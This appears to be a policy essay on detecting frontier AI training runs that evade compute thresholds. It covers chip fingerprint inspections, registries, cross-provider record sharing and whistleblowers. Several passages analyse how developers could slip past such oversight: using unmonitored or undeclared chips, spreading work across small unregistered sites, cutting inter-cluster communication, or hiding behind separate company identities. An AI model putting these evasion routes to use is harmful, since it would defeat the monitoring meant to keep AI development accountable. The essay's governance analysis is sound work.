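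Better algorithms would make the speed limit less effective over time. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that reaching the same capability takes only a third as much compute each year as it did the year before. After one year, about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations would achieve what previously took 10²⁶, and a customer at the original speed limit could complete them in a year. To keep the three-year delay for a model of fixed capability, a regulator would have to cut the speed limit to a third of its previous level every year. These cuts would soon affect many ordinary customers. They would be less necessary if the regulator cared only about models at the frontier, whose training compute keeps rising.

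### What this method could miss

Seferis and Fist support their method with arguments and examples, but haven't tested it in a working data centre. They note that public records of cloud jobs don't represent frontier training, so researchers can't easily measure how many splits the method would miss or how many honest customers it would flag.

One argument is that a customer can't avoid detection by disguising training as other work, because the disguise only adds activity to the operations the model needs. This is convincing for the number of operations but weaker for network traffic, because researchers have found ways to train small models with much less communication between clusters.

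The method also adds up jobs by customer identity, so two companies that appear unrelated get separate totals, however accurately it measures their work. Anthropic faced a similar problem in the distillation cases, where it had to work out which accounts belonged together. Training customers are easier to investigate because there are far fewer of them. Heim and colleagues recommend the checks banks use for high-risk clients, including reports on who ultimately owns or controls the company. These checks can reveal a shell company, but they are less useful against an established firm that secretly trains part of a model for someone else.

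Seferis and Fist concede that the method would fail if separate clusters could train with almost no data passing between them, because it would treat their jobs as unrelated. The experiments they cite, from 2023 and 2024, cut communication about 500-fold, but with only 32 chips and models of up to a billion parameters. They expect that at frontier scale even a thousandfold reduction would leave enough traffic to detect, probably at regular intervals. That seems reasonable for a very large model, but the experiments were too small to show how little communication such a model would need.

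### Looking for evidence on the chips

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a method that depends less on identifying customers. At random moments, each chip would save a digital fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. Inspectors would pick chips at random from a directory of owners, read the fingerprints and ask the owner for training records that explain them. An owner who had broken the limit would have to admit it in those records, falsify them or refuse to provide them.

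A developer might hope to avoid detection by using many chips for a short time, so that most of them save no fingerprint. Shavit's theorem shows that this can't lower the chance of detection. Suppose a run needs N chips for T days, and each chip saves an average of f fingerprints a day. If the developer uses k times as many chips for 1/k of the time, the expected number of chips holding evidence is

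E = kN × (1 − e^(−fT/k))

The term in brackets is the probability that a chip saves at least one fingerprint during the run. Suppose each chip in the original run would save one on average, so fT = 1. Then E is

N × (1 − e⁻¹) ≈ 0.63N

With ten times the chips for a tenth of the time, it is

10N × (1 − e⁻⁰·¹) ≈ 0.95N

The expected number of fingerprints is N in both cases. In the original run, some chips have several and about 37% have none. When the developer spreads the work, fewer fingerprints end up on the same chip, so more chips hold evidence. (The printed proof leaves a logarithm out of a derivative, but the result is still correct, because (1 − e⁻ˣ)/x always falls as x rises.)

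Suppose an owner has 100,000 monitored chips and uses 1,000 of them for the original run, which leaves evidence on about 632. If inspectors choose 300 chips at random afterwards, they have about an 85% chance of finding at least one of those 632. If the owner spreads the run over 10,000 chips, about 952 hold evidence and the chance rises to 94%.

Using fewer chips for longer barely helps the developer avoid detection. Each inspection is less likely to find one of the chips, but inspectors have time for more inspections before the run ends. In Shavit's calculations, a run up to 100 times longer reduced the chance of detection by less than 5%, provided the chips saved fingerprints often enough.

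All this depends on every chip being monitored. If the developer does half the work on unmonitored chips, the expected evidence falls by half, and if it does all the work on them, inspectors will find nothing. Shavit acknowledged that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to locate some of them. The theorem therefore does not cover a developer who moves the work to an old or undeclared cluster.

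Several chip owners can also cooperate on a training run, each using a small share of its chips. Inspectors who visited only one owner would probably find nothing. Shavit proposes treating all owners as a single pool and inspecting chips from all of them. This applies a recipient-style pool to a training run, since it follows the model across everyone who worked on it.

Developers could also report one long run as several short ones, each starting from the weights the previous one produced. Shavit suggested requiring every reported run to start from random weights that an inspector can recreate, so that the inspector could spot weights carried over from an earlier run. Honest developers often continue training existing models, so a practical rule would need to allow this if they also supplied the earlier run's record. This would fit the EU's rule on counting the compute used to produce existing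 weights.

The proposal has unsolved technical problems. Shavit described it as a high-level design, and nobody had a reliable way to prove that a training record was genuine without repeating most of the training. Researchers had already found ways to fool earlier tests of this kind. The theorem is sound, but it assumes that an inspector who finds a fingerprint can interpret it.

### Training across many sites

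Sceptics doubt that large training runs will stay visible. The policy writer Dean Ball made this case in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written after California's governor vetoed the 2024 AI bill. He argued that if customer checks are based on a compute threshold, evaders know how much compute they can use at each data centre without being identified. They could then spread training over several sites, making it harder for the state to see the full scale of a project.

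Ball expects training across multiple sites to improve because honest developers want it too. A large company could use several data centres when no single site has enough electricity. Universities could pool their chips, and Chinese laboratories constrained by US export controls could make better use of the chips they have. The argument is strong because governments would struggle to suppress research with so many legitimate uses. But a company connecting its own data centres can install fast links and identical chips, whereas someone trying to conceal a run may have to combine whatever chips are available.

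Ball doubts that frontier training will ever run on millions of home computers. In 2024 he said nobody knew whether developers could divide a run among data centres with different owners or different types of chips. The distance between sites also matters, because signals take time to travel. He wasn't very worried that leading American companies would use distributed training to hide their work.

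The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned about the dangers of advanced AI, concluded in 2026 that a developer could train past current thresholds by spreading the work across many small unregistered sites, at extra cost.

The EU counts all the computing operations that go into a model, wherever they take place, so using many sites doesn't change the legal total. A developer who reports all of them isn't splitting in the legal sense. But outsiders can no longer check the report by watching a few large data centres.

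### What each proposal assumes someone can see

The optimistic and pessimistic papers agree on more than their titles suggest. Their conclusions differ mainly because they rest on different assumptions about what information is available.

| Source | What someone can see | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Heim and colleagues | Each provider's customers, chips and rental times | The same customer's work at other providers, unless they share records |
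| Seferis and Fist | Large jobs at all major providers, with one identity per customer | Parallel jobs that exchange almost no data |
| Shavit | Every specialised AI chip and its owner | Work on older or consumer chips |
| Hyperdimensional | What each data centre knows about its own customers | The total across data centres |

Ball's example would be much weaker if providers shared records as Seferis and Fist assume, because someone would add up the parts even if each was below the threshold. Without shared records, Seferis and Fist's method would have the same gap that Ball describes. Their disagreement here is mostly about whether governments and companies will build the reporting system, and Ball has good reason to doubt that they will while the US has only proposed general customer checks.

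They also differ on how little communication large-scale training can work with, a technical question that shared records wouldn't settle. Regulators could track this by watching the largest models that developers openly train across separate sites. If those models approached the frontier, that would be a clear sign that regulators should rely less on records from big data centres.

### Registries and their costs

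A chip registry would record who owns each advanced AI chip from the factory onward. Shavit thinks this is feasible because, in 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips advanced enough for efficient AI training. The maker would register each chip's serial number, and later owners would report sales, losses and damage. If chips went missing, the last registered owner would have to explain what had happened.

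A registry can show how much computing an owner's chips could do, though not what they are doing. An owner with 500 H100 chips would need about 30 years to perform 10²⁶ operations at the rate Heim and colleagues estimated. A regulator could ignore that owner unless there were signs that it was working with others. The registry would also help find the unmonitored chips that Shavit's theorem leaves out, at least those sold after the registry began.

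Registering each new chip would cost little, since the buyers are mostly data-centre companies that already track expensive equipment. Adding chips that have already changed hands several times would be much harder. Every country with a suitable factory would also have to take part, or buyers could get chips outside the system. The registry would be valuable to thieves and foreign intelligence services because it would list where the most powerful computers are.

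Governments can also register whole clusters. The 2023 executive order, since revoked, required owners to report clusters that were connected by a fast network and capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster just below that threshold, running at 34% of its peak speed, could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks. As Heim and colleagues observed, the order didn't cover every cluster capable of frontier training. A lower threshold would cover more of them, but also more clusters owned by universities and ordinary companies.

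Counting memory as well as speed would close another gap. A training cluster must hold the model's weights and the intermediate results of its calculations, so a site with slow chips but a lot of memory may be more useful for training a large model than its speed suggests. A regulator could set a limit for each and require sites that exceed either one to register. To avoid registering every large database, it should count only the memory attached to AI chips. Some scientific computing centres that train no large models would still have to register, so the form should be short.

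Neither limit would reveal a group of sites if each site were below it. The regulator would have to add together sites with the same owner or a common customer, which again requires reliably identifying those owners and customers. Lowering both limits until they covered every small site would produce a huge register that few officials could check properly.

### Inspections and whistleblowers

Someone also has to check that the registers are accurate. Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks of cloud companies, and Shavit estimated how many inspectors a worldwide chip inspection system would need. He assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and wanted a 90% chance of finding a training run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end. That would require about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, the system would need 232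 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

The estimate covers only the inspectors and leaves out the cost of new chip features, storing training records, and checking whether those records are genuine. It also assumes that inspectors can visit or collect chips in every participating country. The guarantee in Shavit's formula holds only for runs at least twice the limit, so a regulator who wanted to catch runs just above 10²⁵ would have to inspect as if the limit were half that, which takes about twice as many inspections.

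Developers will worry that inspectors could learn their secrets. Shavit proposed checking training records on a separate set of computers that both sides trust, with no outside connection. The inspector would learn whether the training run followed the rules without seeing the data or weights. Such a system would be expensive for one country to build, but countries that distrust each other might accept it more readily than open access to their data centres.

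A whistleblower may know about a split that none of these records reveal. An engineer who joins the results of several training jobs knows the jobs belong to the same model, even if they ran under different company names. Heim and colleagues suggest a whistleblower scheme, particularly where the developer and the cloud provider are the same company or closely linked. Such a scheme would cost much less than a chip registry and could start sooner.

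A regulator can't count on someone reporting a split. A developer may tell each team only part of what it is doing, and employees who speak up may lose their jobs or be sued for revealing trade secrets. The law would need to protect people who report in good faith, including contractors and cloud-company staff. A report could also be mistaken or malicious, so investigators should compare it with billing records before they act. This is another reason to keep those records for years, even if nobody totals them at the time.
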